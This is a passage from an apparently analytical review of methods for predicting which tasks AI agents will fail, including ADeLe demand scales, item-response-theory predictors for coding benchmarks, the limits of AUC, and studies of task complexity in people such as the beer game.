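Human completion time can also rise when a task becomes easier for an AI agent. In one of METR's tasks, a person or agent has to find a fact in "the AR report", which is among a set of local files. METR made a messier version by giving the files and folders meaningless names and removing the report's name from the instructions. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34 to 50 per cent. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without the name,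 it searched more widely and found the report more often.

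## The eighteen demand scales of ADeLe

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", rates each question on eighteen scales. The rating on each scale, called a demand level, is how much of one ability or kind of knowledge the question requires. By contrast, a completion time doesn't show which abilities a task requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) bases ADeLe on a list of abilities drawn from human psychology, research on animal minds and AI. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* under the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

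ADeLe partly avoids Hackman's objection that abilities belong to the performer, because its ratings come from the text of the question rather than from any model's results.

### How a question gets its ratings

Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, finding details in a text and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, from everyday customs to natural science. The other two are Atypicality, which is how unlikely a question is to have appeared online or in textbooks, and Volume, which is how long the question takes to answer. A separate rating, Unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, so a question with four options scores 75 per cent.

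Zhou and colleagues chose the scales in advance instead of deriving them from test results. One statistical study of earlier models had found three underlying abilities, and another had found only one. With fixed scales, testing a new model doesn't change the scores of the old ones, whereas in item response theory it can.

Each scale has a rubric, a written guide that describes the levels from 0 to 5+ and gives three examples of each. In the rubric for formal sciences, basic arithmetic is at level 1, the concept of an algorithm at level 3, the fundamental theorem of calculus at level 4 and homological algebra at level 5+. A question can be high on one scale and low on another. For example, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and a question asks where Sally will look for it. The question might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

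GPT-4o rated all 16,108 questions on the eighteen scales, using one rubric at a time, which produced 289,944 ratings. To check them, five of the researchers rated 50 questions per scale, with three people rating each question, and then met to settle their larger disagreements. They measured agreement with the r_WG index, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from random ratings. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before the meeting, and agreement between GPT-4o and their final ratings averaged 0.86. By the standard formula, two ratings one level apart on a six-level scale score about 0.83, so these averages allow for many one-level differences.

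Zhou and colleagues also wanted each level to mean the same on every scale. As a rule of thumb, a tenth as many people can answer correctly at each successive level, so about one person in ten can answer a level 2 question and one in a thousand a level 4 question. This makes a demand level partly a measure of difficulty for people, although GPT-4o estimated it from the rubric rather than from human test results. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to tie the levels to success rates in the world population. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab that uses some of the same data, calls this extrapolation too fragile for now.

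### From ratings to a prediction

To measure a model's ability, Zhou and colleagues plot its success rate against the demand level, one scale at a time. At level 3 of the natural science scale, for example, they use only questions rated 3 on that scale and no higher than 3 on any other, which makes it less likely that another demand caused the failures. They then fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, much like METR's time horizon. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science by this measure.

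Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. The model exceeds the question's demands on three scales but falls two levels short on the second, so they can predict that it will fail and explain why.

The Nature version includes a formula that turns such gaps into a probability:

S = ( (s₁ʳ + s₂ʳ + … + sₙʳ) / n )^(1/r), where sᵢ = σ(aᵢ − dᵢ)

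Here aᵢ is the model's ability on scale i, dᵢ is the question's demand, and r sets the kind of average. This example leaves out the full formula's term for guessing.

| Scale | Ability | Demand | Gap | σ(gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |

With r = 1, the ordinary average, S is 0.67. With r = 0.25, the value that worked best in Zhou and colleagues' tests, it is 0.57. Both values predict that the model will probably succeed on the question they use as an example of failure. Averaging lets strengths on some scales make up for a weakness on another, and with eighteen scales a single weakness has even less effect. The question also makes no demand on scale 1, yet that scale contributes only 0.73, even though the model can't fail for lack of an ability it doesn't need. In tests, the formula ranked questions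 fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.757, but its probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points on average.

The ability estimates can also be wrong. *Tracking AI progress* gives the example of a question rated 4 for formal sciences and 3 for natural sciences, and a model with an ability of 6 in formal sciences and 1 in natural sciences. The model fails because it doesn't know enough natural science. The method counts this as a failure in formal sciences because that demand is higher, and leaves the question out when it estimates the model's ability in natural sciences.

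Zhou and colleagues' main predictor avoids these problems because it doesn't use the ability scores. It is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts questions by a series of thresholds, such as logical reasoning above 3 and then Volume above 2. Zhou and colleagues train a separate forest for each model, using the question ratings and the model's record of right and wrong answers. If the forest predicts well, the ratings must contain useful information, but that doesn't show that the ability scores are right.

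### How well the ratings predict failure

The questions come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek answered them, and their overall accuracy ranged from 10 per cent for Babbage-002 to 84 per cent for o1. Zhou and colleagues tested each predictor on new questions from tasks used in its training, on tasks left out of its training, and on whole benchmarks left out.

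They compared the ratings with two predictors based on the question's text. One uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other is a small Llama model that they fine-tuned, or trained further, to predict success. The Nature version adds simpler predictors, including a single rating of overall difficulty from 1 to 5, also by GPT-4o. The table gives average AUCs, weighted toward the more accurate models.

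| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Text embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Only Atypicality, Volume and Unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

(The captions for the difficulty rating's results on new tasks and new benchmarks seem to be swapped in the Nature supplement. The table follows the ADeLe figures quoted in those captions.)

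On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model did as well as the ratings, but training it took 300 GPU hours for each model it had to predict, while training a forest took four seconds once the ratings existed. The ratings were also more accurate on new tasks and new benchmarks. The embeddings did worse than guessing on new benchmarks, probably because the predictor had learned patterns specific to the old ones. The forest's probabilities were also accurate, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. Each forest predicts only one model's answers, so mixing strong and weak models doesn't inflate these AUCs.

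GPT-4o was the most predictable of the fifteen models, and the fact that it also rated the questions explains little of this result. Its AUC on familiar tasks was 0.882 with its own ratings. When Zhou and colleagues used ratings by DeepSeek-V3 instead, GPT-4o was still the most predictable, with an AUC of 0.876.

Of the comparisons here, the one with a single difficulty rating comes closest to testing a framework based on human psychology against a difficulty label. ADeLe's AUC is higher by about 0.11 on familiar and new tasks but by only 0.05 on new benchmarks. The 0.05 lead comes almost entirely from the nine models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. The simple average of their AUCs on new benchmarks is 0.77 with ADeLe and 0.68 with the single rating. For the six reasoning models, which are closer to those that now power most agents, the averages are 0.70 and 0.69.

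Zhou and colleagues think prediction is worse for the strongest models because the collection has too few questions hard enough for them. If so, adding harder questions could restore ADeLe's lead. The single rating also came from a language model that saw only the question. A benchmark author who knows the solution might give a better label, as might the developers who labelled SWE-bench Verified. The result therefore doesn't show how ADeLe would compare with such labels.

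### Ten sums in one question

Atypicality, Volume and Unguessability alone predict model success on familiar tasks with an AUC of 0.742. Much of what makes benchmark questions hard for models therefore has little to do with the reasoning or knowledge they are supposed to test. One cause is what Zhou and colleagues call amalgamation, making a question harder by bundling several easy ones together. If a model gets simple sums right 98 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it will get all ten sums in a bundled question right only 82 per cent of the time. The bundled question requires the same level of quantitative reasoning as a single sum, though a test author might take the lower score as a sign that the model is weak at arithmetic.

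The Volume scale is meant to capture this difference. It rates how long a fully competent person would need to read and complete the task. Level 1 runs from one second to one minute. The upper limit then rises tenfold with each level through level 4, and level 5+ covers anything over 1,000 minutes, or about 16 hours. Levels this wide can still miss the difference, because if one sum takes five seconds and ten take fifty, both versions are at level 1.

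Wood's component complexity doesn't rise for the bundle of ten sums either, because it counts only distinct acts. It would rise if the sums were replaced with ten different easy operations, but Volume would stay the same as long as the total time did. If each sum starts from the previous answer, coordinative complexity rises from 0 to 9, but Volume hardly changes. GPT-4o might rate the linked sums higher on logical reasoning, but no ADeLe scale counts dependencies.

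ADeLe can distinguish tasks that score the same on Wood's index. A question about drug interactions and one about train times could have the same number of acts, cues and dependencies, but a model without medical knowledge would fail only the first. On the clinic's rota, an agent might fail because it is likely to misjudge how a colleague will react to a request, which ADeLe could show, or because the messages have to wait for four earlier decisions, which Wood's index could show. A predictor could therefore reasonably use both kinds of measure.

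Volume is closer to METR's human completion times, but GPT-4o estimates it using a rubric that assumes the person already has all the necessary information, tools and skills. METR's participants often had to work out what to do. *Tracking AI progress* reports that the best models' ability on the Volume scale has risen roughly linearly over time. Each level represents about ten times as much work as the one below it, so this matches the exponential growth that METR found.

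The levels are less believable. At least one of the 21 models in that analysis scored above 5 on every group of scales, including Volume. Taken literally, that Volume score means the model would succeed at least half the time on jobs that take a competent person 16 hours. But Zhou and colleagues left out tasks with long answers so that a language model could grade the results, and the collection has no questions above level 5. *Tracking AI progress* warns that ability scores above 5 are less reliable for this reason.

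### From single answers to agent runs

In all these tests, the models answered each text question in a single response, without tools. A rota question would include everyone's leave, qualifications and hours, and ask who can cover Wednesday. An agent doing the real job has to find that information, and it can overlook a file, overwrite the rota or send a message to the wrong person. In the ADeLe tests, nothing changes while the model is answering and a wrong answer has no effect on later questions, so the results provide no evidence about dynamic complexity or mistakes that can't be undone.

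An agent's task would also be hard to rate in advance. If a colleague refuses the Wednesday shift, the agent may need to work out whether a different offer would change their mind, but a rater couldn't predict this from the original instruction. The rubrics also have no rule for combining ratings across a long run. If fifty steps each require level 2 reasoning, taking the highest rating gives level 2, the same as for a single step. The Volume rating would rise, but a single long step would raise it too.

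Ge and colleagues found evidence of a similar problem in coding tasks. They argue that the text of an ordinary question often conveys its full difficulty, but that predictions for coding agents improve with information about the state of the project, the tests and the reference solution. A rater who sees only the instruction would miss this information. A model might also need a different ability profile for each scaffold, since a tool such as a calculator could make up for weak arithmetic.

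*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the approach to propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do, but its demand ratings still describe individual prompts. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) deals directly with agents but uses its own criteria instead of the ADeLe scales. It proposes taking tasks from benchmarks such as GAIA and SWE-bench, disrupting them in five ways, and reporting a score for each of five criteria alongside the agent's overall success rate. A low score on one of these criteria would point to a problem with planning, such as failing to revise a plan after feedback.

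*Agentic Cognitive Depth* also argues that progress on single-answer tests is partly separate from progress over a whole run. If so, a model could gain a level on every ADeLe scale without getting better at recovering when a colleague turns down a shift. Researchers could check this by testing whether models with higher ADeLe abilities also succeed more often on disrupted agent tasks.

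## Two attempts to predict agent failure before the run

Running agents is an expensive way to find out which tasks are hard. A single pass through SWE-bench Verified cost $22,000 for one self-improving coding agent, according to Ge and colleagues, who tried to predict agents' results on coding tasks from the tasks themselves. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tried the same on 17 benchmarks, most of them outside software engineering. (A rollout is one attempt by an agent.)

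Both studies first fit an item response theory model to records of past attempts, which gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β. They then look for task features that predict β and can be known before any agent attempts the task.

### Fifteen ratings per task

Ge and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and two harder benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and GSO. SWE-bench Pro has the same format as SWE-bench Verified but draws on a wider range of projects. In GSO, the agent must make a program run at least 95 per cent as fast as an expert's improved version.

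For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 read the instruction, the tests and the reference solution, then rated twelve features, mostly from 1 to 5. Debugging complexity, for example, is 1 if the cause of the bug is obvious and 5 if finding it requires investigating the software's internals in depth. GPT-5.4 rated three more features after exploring the project's files as an agent, with instructions not to solve the task.

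The features don't come from Wood's model. Matching them to its closest parts gives this result:

| Closest part of Wood's model | Rubric features |
|---|---|
| Component complexity | Size of the codebase; how much of it the agent must understand or change; how spread out the solution is |
| Coordinative complexity | Complexity of the solution; risk of side effects |
| Dynamic complexity | None |
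| No match | Hints at the solution; specialist knowledge; logical reasoning; atypicality; difficulty of checking the answer; how specific the bug report is; debugging complexity; whether similar bugs are common; how many unusual cases the tests cover; complexity of the programming language |

Even the features that match do so only loosely. The solution rating rises when fixes depend on one another, but also when they need a clever algorithm. The risk of side effects concerns dependencies between the changed code and other software, not between the agent's own acts. Three of the unmatched features (knowledge, reasoning and atypicality) resemble ADeLe's scales.

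Ge and colleagues used embeddings as an alternative to the ratings. To produce each one, they gave a language model the task and its solution, asked how difficult the task would be for a coding agent, and recorded the model's internal activations just before it answered.

The next step turns either description into a predicted difficulty. With the ratings, the formula is

β̂ = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₅x₁₅

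where each x is a rating and each w is a weight. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

Σ(β − β̂)² + λ Σw²

The first sum measures how far the predictions are from the difficulties estimated with item response theory. The second penalises large weights, and λ controls how strongly. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so without the penalty the formula could give a feature a large weight because of a coincidence in a few of them.

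The paper doesn't give the fitted weights, so readers can't tell whether the five features that resemble Wood's model contribute more than the other ten. Even if it did, the weights would need careful interpretation, because ridge regression splits weight between ratings that rise together, and large projects often have spread-out solutions.

### Separate abilities for models and scaffolds

To combine results from several benchmarks, Ge and colleagues split an agent's ability in two:

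P = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β)

Public leaderboards rarely include the same agent, but they often include the same model with different scaffolds, so the benchmarks can be placed on one scale through the models they share. On this scale, Claude Opus 4.6 has an ability of 3.33 and the Terminus 2 scaffold has −0.49. Together they have a 48 per cent chance of solving a GSO task of average difficulty (2.91) and a 98 per cent chance of solving an average SWE-bench Verified task (−0.87). The average difficulties exclude tasks that no agent solved.

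The formula assumes that a good scaffold helps every model by the same amount. Splitting ability into model and scaffold parts lowered the AUC by no more than 0.005 on any of the four benchmarks, which supports the assumption. The test is weak, though, because the average model on Terminal-Bench appeared with only about three scaffolds, and 46 of the 72 scaffolds across all four benchmarks appeared just once. The estimated ability of each of those 46 depends heavily on the one model that used it.

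### How much the ratings add

Ge and colleagues compared their predictions with a baseline and an upper bound. For new tasks from a familiar benchmark, the baseline is the agent's average success rate on the other tasks, which doesn't account for differences between tasks. The upper bound is item response theory fitted to all the results, including those being predicted. The last column below shows the share of the gap between the baseline and the upper bound that the better predictor closes.

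| Test | Baseline | Ratings | Ratings and embeddings | Upper bound | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.842 | 0.945 | 55% |
| New tasks, SWE-bench Pro | 0.657 | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.918 | 39% |
| New tasks, GSO | 0.714 | 0.786 | 0.804 | 0.914 | 45% |
| New tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.734 | 0.806 | 0.810 | 0.932 | 38% |
| Held-out benchmark, SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.677 | 0.909 | 37% |
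| Held-out benchmark, GSO | 0.637 | 0.735 | 0.719 | 0.911 | 36% |

The upper bound for GSO is probably too high. In another test, Ge and colleagues hid some results, fitted an item response theory model to the rest and used it to predict the hidden ones. The AUC was about 0.94 on SWE-bench Verified, close to the upper bound, but only 0.81 on GSO. GSO has results from few agents, so its difficulty estimates fit the results used to produce them much better than they predict new ones. If 0.81 is taken as the upper bound, the predictor's AUC of 0.804 on GSO closes nearly all of the gap.

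Most people who want a prediction won't have everything that the rating model was given. A manager deciding whether to give an agent a new job, for example, doesn't have the reference solution that a benchmark author has. Ge and colleagues therefore added the sources of information one at a time. On SWE-bench Verified, ratings based on the instruction alone gave an AUC of 0.787. Adding the project's files raised it to 0.798, the tests to 0.834 and the solution to 0.848. They selected the 15 features again at each stage, so the 0.848 differs slightly from the figure in the table. On GSO, nearly all of the improvement came from the solution. On Terminal-Bench, the instruction alone gave 0.799 and everything else added only 0.011.

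It isn't clear why the tests improve prediction so much on SWE-bench Verified. Thorough tests may make a task harder to pass, or they may only reveal difficulty that the instruction leaves out. Some of the improvement could also come from unfair tests, which would make a task hard for reasons unrelated to its complexity.

The predictions also depend on which model does the rating. When GPT-5.4 replaced Claude Opus 4.6 as the rater of the twelve main features, the AUC with embeddings fell from 0.804 to 0.701 on GSO, slightly below the baseline, but rose from 0.810 to 0.828 on Terminal-Bench. Ge and colleagues chose Opus because it did reasonably well on all four benchmarks, which biases the published results somewhat upward.

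Their choice of features raises a similar problem for the held-out tests. They picked the 15 features by hand from a list of 28 because these were useful across benchmarks. They used a different random split for this choice, but the tasks were the same. Results from SWE-bench Pro and GSO therefore had some influence on the predictor, even though both benchmarks were supposed to be held out.

The baseline for held-out benchmarks is also easier to beat. It scores each model by its raw success rate on whichever tasks it attempted from the other three benchmarks. A model tested only on GSO would look weaker than one tested only on SWE-bench Verified, even if they were equally able. Item response theory corrects for differences in task difficulty, so part of the rise from 0.571 to 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro may come from better estimates of model ability rather than task difficulty. Combining the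 corrected abilities with the same difficulty for every task would have separated the two effects, but Ge and colleagues don't report that result.

### A high AUC with no information about tasks

Krsteski and Meyer object to using AUC for this purpose because differences between agents can inflate it. Suppose a strong agent passes 8 of 10 tasks and a weak one passes 2. A predictor that gives all the strong agent's attempts one score and all the weak agent's attempts a lower one ranks 64 of the 100 pairs of a success and a failure correctly and 4 incorrectly. The other 32 are ties, which count as half, so its AUC is 0.80.

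Krsteski and Meyer found the same effect in real data. Their collection has 415,470 results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks. They kept the fitted abilities of the agents and replaced the task difficulties with deliberately poor ones:

| Difficulty assigned to each task | AUC | Rank correlation with fitted difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Its own fitted difficulty | 0.937 | 1.000 |
| The average for its benchmark | 0.806 | 0.519 |
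| One constant for every task | 0.715 | Undefined |
| The difficulty of a random other task | 0.610 | −0.011 |

Using the benchmark average raises the AUC to 0.806, although it gives every task in a benchmark the same prediction. Even the rank correlation is fairly good, at 0.519, because some benchmarks are much harder than others. But a benchmark author couldn't use this predictor to find out which of 50 draft tasks are too easy.

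The criticism applies only partly to Ge and colleagues' results. Their baseline in effect gives every new task the same difficulty, and its AUC on SWE-bench Verified, 0.718, is almost the same as Krsteski and Meyer's 0.715. The rise to 0.842 must therefore come mainly from information about the tasks. Each of their tests also covers a single benchmark, so differences between benchmarks, such as GSO being harder than SWE-bench Verified, can't raise the predictor's score. Ge and colleagues report no rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty, so it is unknown how well the predictor orders the tasks.

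AUC can also mislead in the other direction when researchers build monitors to detect during a run that the agent is about to fail. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, scored 80,036 coding runs using only how often the same model failed its other attempts at the same task, and got an AUC of 0.945. That failure rate cannot predict better than chance which of two attempts by the same agent at the same task will fail, but this hardly affects the AUC because fewer than one in a thousand comparisons is between two such attempts. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) is the extreme case, because each model attempts each problem once and no such pairs exist.

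Differences between tasks explain much of the pattern of success and failure among coding agents. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a difficulty score alone reached an AUC of 0.92, while predictors that used data from the run reached only 0.62 to 0.63. A complexity measure that captured most of this difficulty would be very useful, but it would give every attempt at a task the same score. If an agent passed a task in three out of six runs, the measure couldn't be used to predict which three.

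Even an imperfect ranking of tasks can save money. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs with a budget of two million tokens (the pieces of text that models process). Within that budget, the model solved 53 of 500 tasks when it took them in order, and about 167 when it started with those that another model had solved most often relative to their cost. The ranking used each task's average cost for the tested model, which nobody would know in advance, so the real saving would be smaller.

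### Ranking tasks within a benchmark

Krsteski and Meyer standardised the difficulties within each benchmark by subtracting the benchmark's average and dividing by the spread of its difficulties. This removed the advantage of knowing which benchmark a task came from. On Ge and colleagues' scale, for instance, a difficulty of 3 is ordinary for GSO but very high for SWE-bench Verified. After standardising, a predictor scores well only if it can tell which tasks are hard compared with others in the same benchmark.

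Their simplest feature is the length of the text that describes the task, its environment and the available actions. The most unusual is entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next in a text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first wrote out its reasoning about the task. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then estimated, at each point in that reasoning, the probability of every word or part of a word that might come next.

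The formula is the same as TACOM's, except that p is the probability of a continuation instead of the share of steps in a group. Two equally likely continuations give an entropy of 1 bit, while a split of 99 per cent to 1 per cent gives 0.08 bits. A procedure with many different steps could therefore have a high TACOM score but low entropy on this measure, if each step is easy to predict from the text before it.

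Krsteski and Meyer also tried embeddings of the reasoning text. They then combined everything with benchmark details, structural properties of the text and entropy from four more models. The table gives rank correlations with standardised difficulty.

| Features | New tasks, familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Text length | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embeddings | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy | 0.193 | 0.137 |
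| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

The complexity scores of Doleh and colleagues closely tracked the number of words. If such scores also mainly reflected length on agent tasks, the result for text length suggests that they would do little to predict which benchmark tasks agents fail.

With all features combined, the predictor is better than chance but far from reliable. A separate comparison of statistical methods gives a more intuitive measure, how often the predictor picks the harder of two tasks from the same benchmark. Ridge regression was right for 68 per cent of pairs in familiar benchmarks and 60 per cent in unseen ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The rank correlations in that comparison, 0.454 and 0.277, are higher than those in the table. The comparison used fewer, larger test groups for the familiar benchmarks, but this can't explain the difference for the unseen ones.

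More flexible methods didn't solve the problem of unseen benchmarks. A random forest had the highest correlation on familiar benchmarks, 0.475, and the lowest on unseen ones, 0.130. It had probably learned patterns specific to individual benchmarks.

The correlation also varied widely across unseen benchmarks. With ridge regression, the standard deviation between benchmarks was 0.259, almost as large as the average correlation, so the predictor must have been close to useless on some of them. Part of this variation is noise from small benchmarks. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger collection from which these data come, and two of its benchmarks, RE-Bench and CyBench, have only 5 and 15 tasks. A rank correlation over five tasks can change a lot when two of them swap places.

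The 0.842 for Ge and colleagues' ratings can't be compared directly with the 0.399 for entropy, because the first is an AUC that includes differences between agents and the second is a rank correlation that excludes them. Ge and colleagues' rating model also saw tests and solutions, which Krsteski and Meyer's features leave out. The two studies are not independent, because *Messier* includes the results that Ge and colleagues released for all four of their benchmarks.

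Human completion time tracked difficulty on unseen benchmarks better than any of these features did. Krsteski and Meyer used fitted difficulty to predict completion time for the 1,676 tasks that had one. The rank correlation was 0.42 overall and averaged 0.46 on benchmarks left out of the fit, about twice the 0.225 for all text features. This favours a measure based on people, but the two figures cover different sets of tasks. Some of the times are also estimates, such as those for SWE-bench Verified, which come from annotations like the ones behind its difficulty labels.

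### Finding broken and memorised tasks

A task can be much harder or easier for agents than its description suggests. Krsteski and Meyer measure this gap with a residual, the standardised difficulty calculated from agents' results minus the predicted standardised difficulty. A large positive residual could mean that the tests are unfair or the task is impossible, and a negative one could mean that models saw the solution during training.

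They illustrate this with two tasks from SWE-bench Verified, both from the web framework Django:

| Task | Success rate | Observed difficulty | Predicted difficulty | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-14725 | 9.0% | 1.46 | 0.05 | +1.41 |
| django-11451 | 71.8% | −0.51 | 0.05 | −0.56 |

The explanations come from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The tests for the first task need a setting called "edit_only", which the instruction doesn't explicitly require. For the second task, GPT-5.2 could write out the correct fix from memory after seeing a short piece of the task description.

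Both residuals have the expected sign, but this is very weak evidence for the method. The predicted difficulty is the same for both tasks, so it doesn't distinguish them. The first task's success rate alone shows that it is unusually hard. The second residual isn't unusual. If residuals follow a bell curve and the predictor is as accurate as the overall results suggest, about a quarter of all tasks would have a residual at least as low, which would mean more than 100 suspect tasks in a benchmark of 500.

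A task can be both broken and memorised, and these have opposite effects on its residual. When GPT-5.2 solved django-14725, its reasoning included the fact that Django had added "edit_only" around version 4.1, which could have come from the release notes. Models with this knowledge can pass the unfair test and bring the task's average difficulty back down. A single residual for all agents can hide this effect, but calculating residuals separately for older and newer models might reveal it.

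OpenAI's audit would allow a better test. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). If the method works, the 82 faulty tasks should have clearly higher residuals than the other 56, which o3 also failed to solve consistently. Krsteski and Meyer report residuals only for the two examples.

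Faulty tasks also affect the first study. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. Engineers identified 249 of the 731 tasks as broken, and a review by AI agents with a human check identified 200. The most common faults include tests that require details missing from the instruction and tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. These faults help explain why predictions on that benchmark are poor. They also limit what a complexity measure could achieve there, because counting acts, cues and dependencies in the instruction won't show that the tests require something else.

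### The missing comparison with difficulty labels

Neither study scores its tasks with Wood's index, Campbell's typology or TACOM, or reports how well the benchmark authors' own difficulty labels would have predicted the same results. For Terminal-Bench, Ge and colleagues included the author's label of easy, medium or hard in the prompt for the rating model, reasoning that a benchmark designer would already have a rough idea of a task's difficulty. The 0.806 for their ratings on that benchmark may therefore be partly due to the label, but how much is unknown.

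Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues provide the nearest thing to a baseline for how well task labels predict failure. They analysed runs by 17 models on 134 tasks from *LiveClawBench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants. The benchmark groups its tasks into three difficulty levels, on which agents failed 31, 71 and 96 per cent of runs. A predictor using only a task's level and subject area had an AUC of 0.826. One using only the model's identity had 0.568, and one using all three had 0.845.

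These labels seem to work much better than those on SWE-bench Verified, where the AUC for individual agents was at most 0.68. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues don't give a result for the level alone, so part of the difference may come from the subject areas. The LiveClawBench levels also separate the tasks more sharply.

LiveClawBench also gives each task a profile of complexity factors, grouped along three axes, one of which covers the software environment. These factors describe what makes a task complex instead of only giving it a level, though they aren't Wood's. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used only the levels. They could have tested the profiles against the levels on the same recorded runs, without running any agent again.

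## Tasks that change while the work is under way

Step counts, difficulty labels and ratings all describe a task before anyone starts it. Outside events then change some tasks, as when a second nurse at the clinic calls in sick with the rota half done. The manager's own decisions can also change the task. A part-timer who takes the Wednesday shift may reach the 40-hour cap and be unavailable on Friday. If an agency covers Wednesday instead, the part-timer is still free on Friday, but the clinic has less money for the rest of the month.

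If the second nurse's call is written into the test, its timing is known, so an analyst can apply Wood's formula for dynamic complexity in advance. Changes that managers cause themselves are much harder to count, because each manager's earlier decisions lead to a different situation on Friday. If the analyst counts only the changes that follow the best decisions, the task looks simple, since a manager who chose well on Wednesday has little left to fix. Counting the changes that a particular manager faced makes the complexity score depend on that manager's mistakes, which is the circularity Hackman warned about.

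### Small systems that are hard to control

Psychologists study complex problem solving with computer simulations, such as the "cherry tree" puzzle, in which people cause many of the changes themselves. People first learn which inputs affect which outputs, and then try to bring the outputs to target values. The outputs may also change on their own.

Beckmann and Goode argue that the complexity of such a system depends on how many cues people have to process at the same time. To set one output, a person has to consider everything that influences it, but can deal with the outputs one after another. The largest number of influences on any single output should therefore matter more than the size of the system.

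They tested this on data from 287 students, each assigned at random to one of four systems. The students watched a recorded demonstration of their system, then had seven trials to reach and hold the targets. Their control score was

Score = 100 × average of (1 − d / d_max)

where d is the distance between the student's settings and the best ones in a trial, and d_max is the largest distance possible.

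| System | Variables | Relationships | Most influences on one output | Average control score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 6 | 3 | 1 | 90.3 |
| II | 6 | 6 | 2 | 57.1 |
| III | 12 | 12 | 2 | 56.5 |
| IV | 6 | 7 | 3 | 62.5 |

System III has twice as many variables and relationships as system II, yet students controlled it about equally well. This is good evidence against using size to measure complexity. The evidence for Beckmann and Goode's own measure is weaker. Students did far better on system I than on system II, but system I has both fewer influences per output and half as many relationships, so either could explain the difference. By their measure, system IV should have been the hardest, but students controlled it slightly better than system II.

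Beckmann and Goode speculate that students could get close enough to system IV's targets while ignoring one of the three influences. If so, the same system can be simple or complex depending on its starting state and its targets, and counting its parts would miss this difference.

People can sometimes control a system without understanding it, by reversing whatever made things worse and repeating whatever helped. This works best when they can see the effect of each decision before making the next. Beckmann and Goode expect delays to make causes harder to detect, but their experiment didn't vary the delay.

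### The beer game

In the beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, the effects of a decision arrive weeks later. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three decide how many cases of beer to order from the next player up the chain, and the factory decides how many to brew. Beer takes at least three or four weeks to arrive after it is ordered. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case that a player owes a customer costs $1.00. The players may not discuss their plans, and only the retailer sees what the public buys.

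In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) analysed 11 games played by students and business executives. Customers ordered four cases a week at first, then eight a week from week 5 until play stopped at about week 36. Sterman compared the teams' costs with the lowest cost that a simple ordering rule could achieve with the same information.

| Position | Average cost | Benchmark cost | Average peak order (cases per week) |
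|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $383 | $46 | 15 |
| Wholesaler | $635 | $50 | 19 |
| Distributor | $630 | $54 | 27 |
| Factory | $380 | $54 | 32 |
| Whole team | $2,028 | $204 | |

The teams' costs were ten times the benchmark. Customer demand rose once, by four cases, but orders climbed higher at each stage and then collapsed as the surplus beer arrived. This growth in the swings from stage to stage is called the bullwhip effect. The true average cost was probably somewhat higher, because Sterman discarded 37 of the 48 games for accounting errors, and the discarded games tended to cost slightly more.

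Sterman explains the players' orders with this rule:

Order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − w × beer on order)

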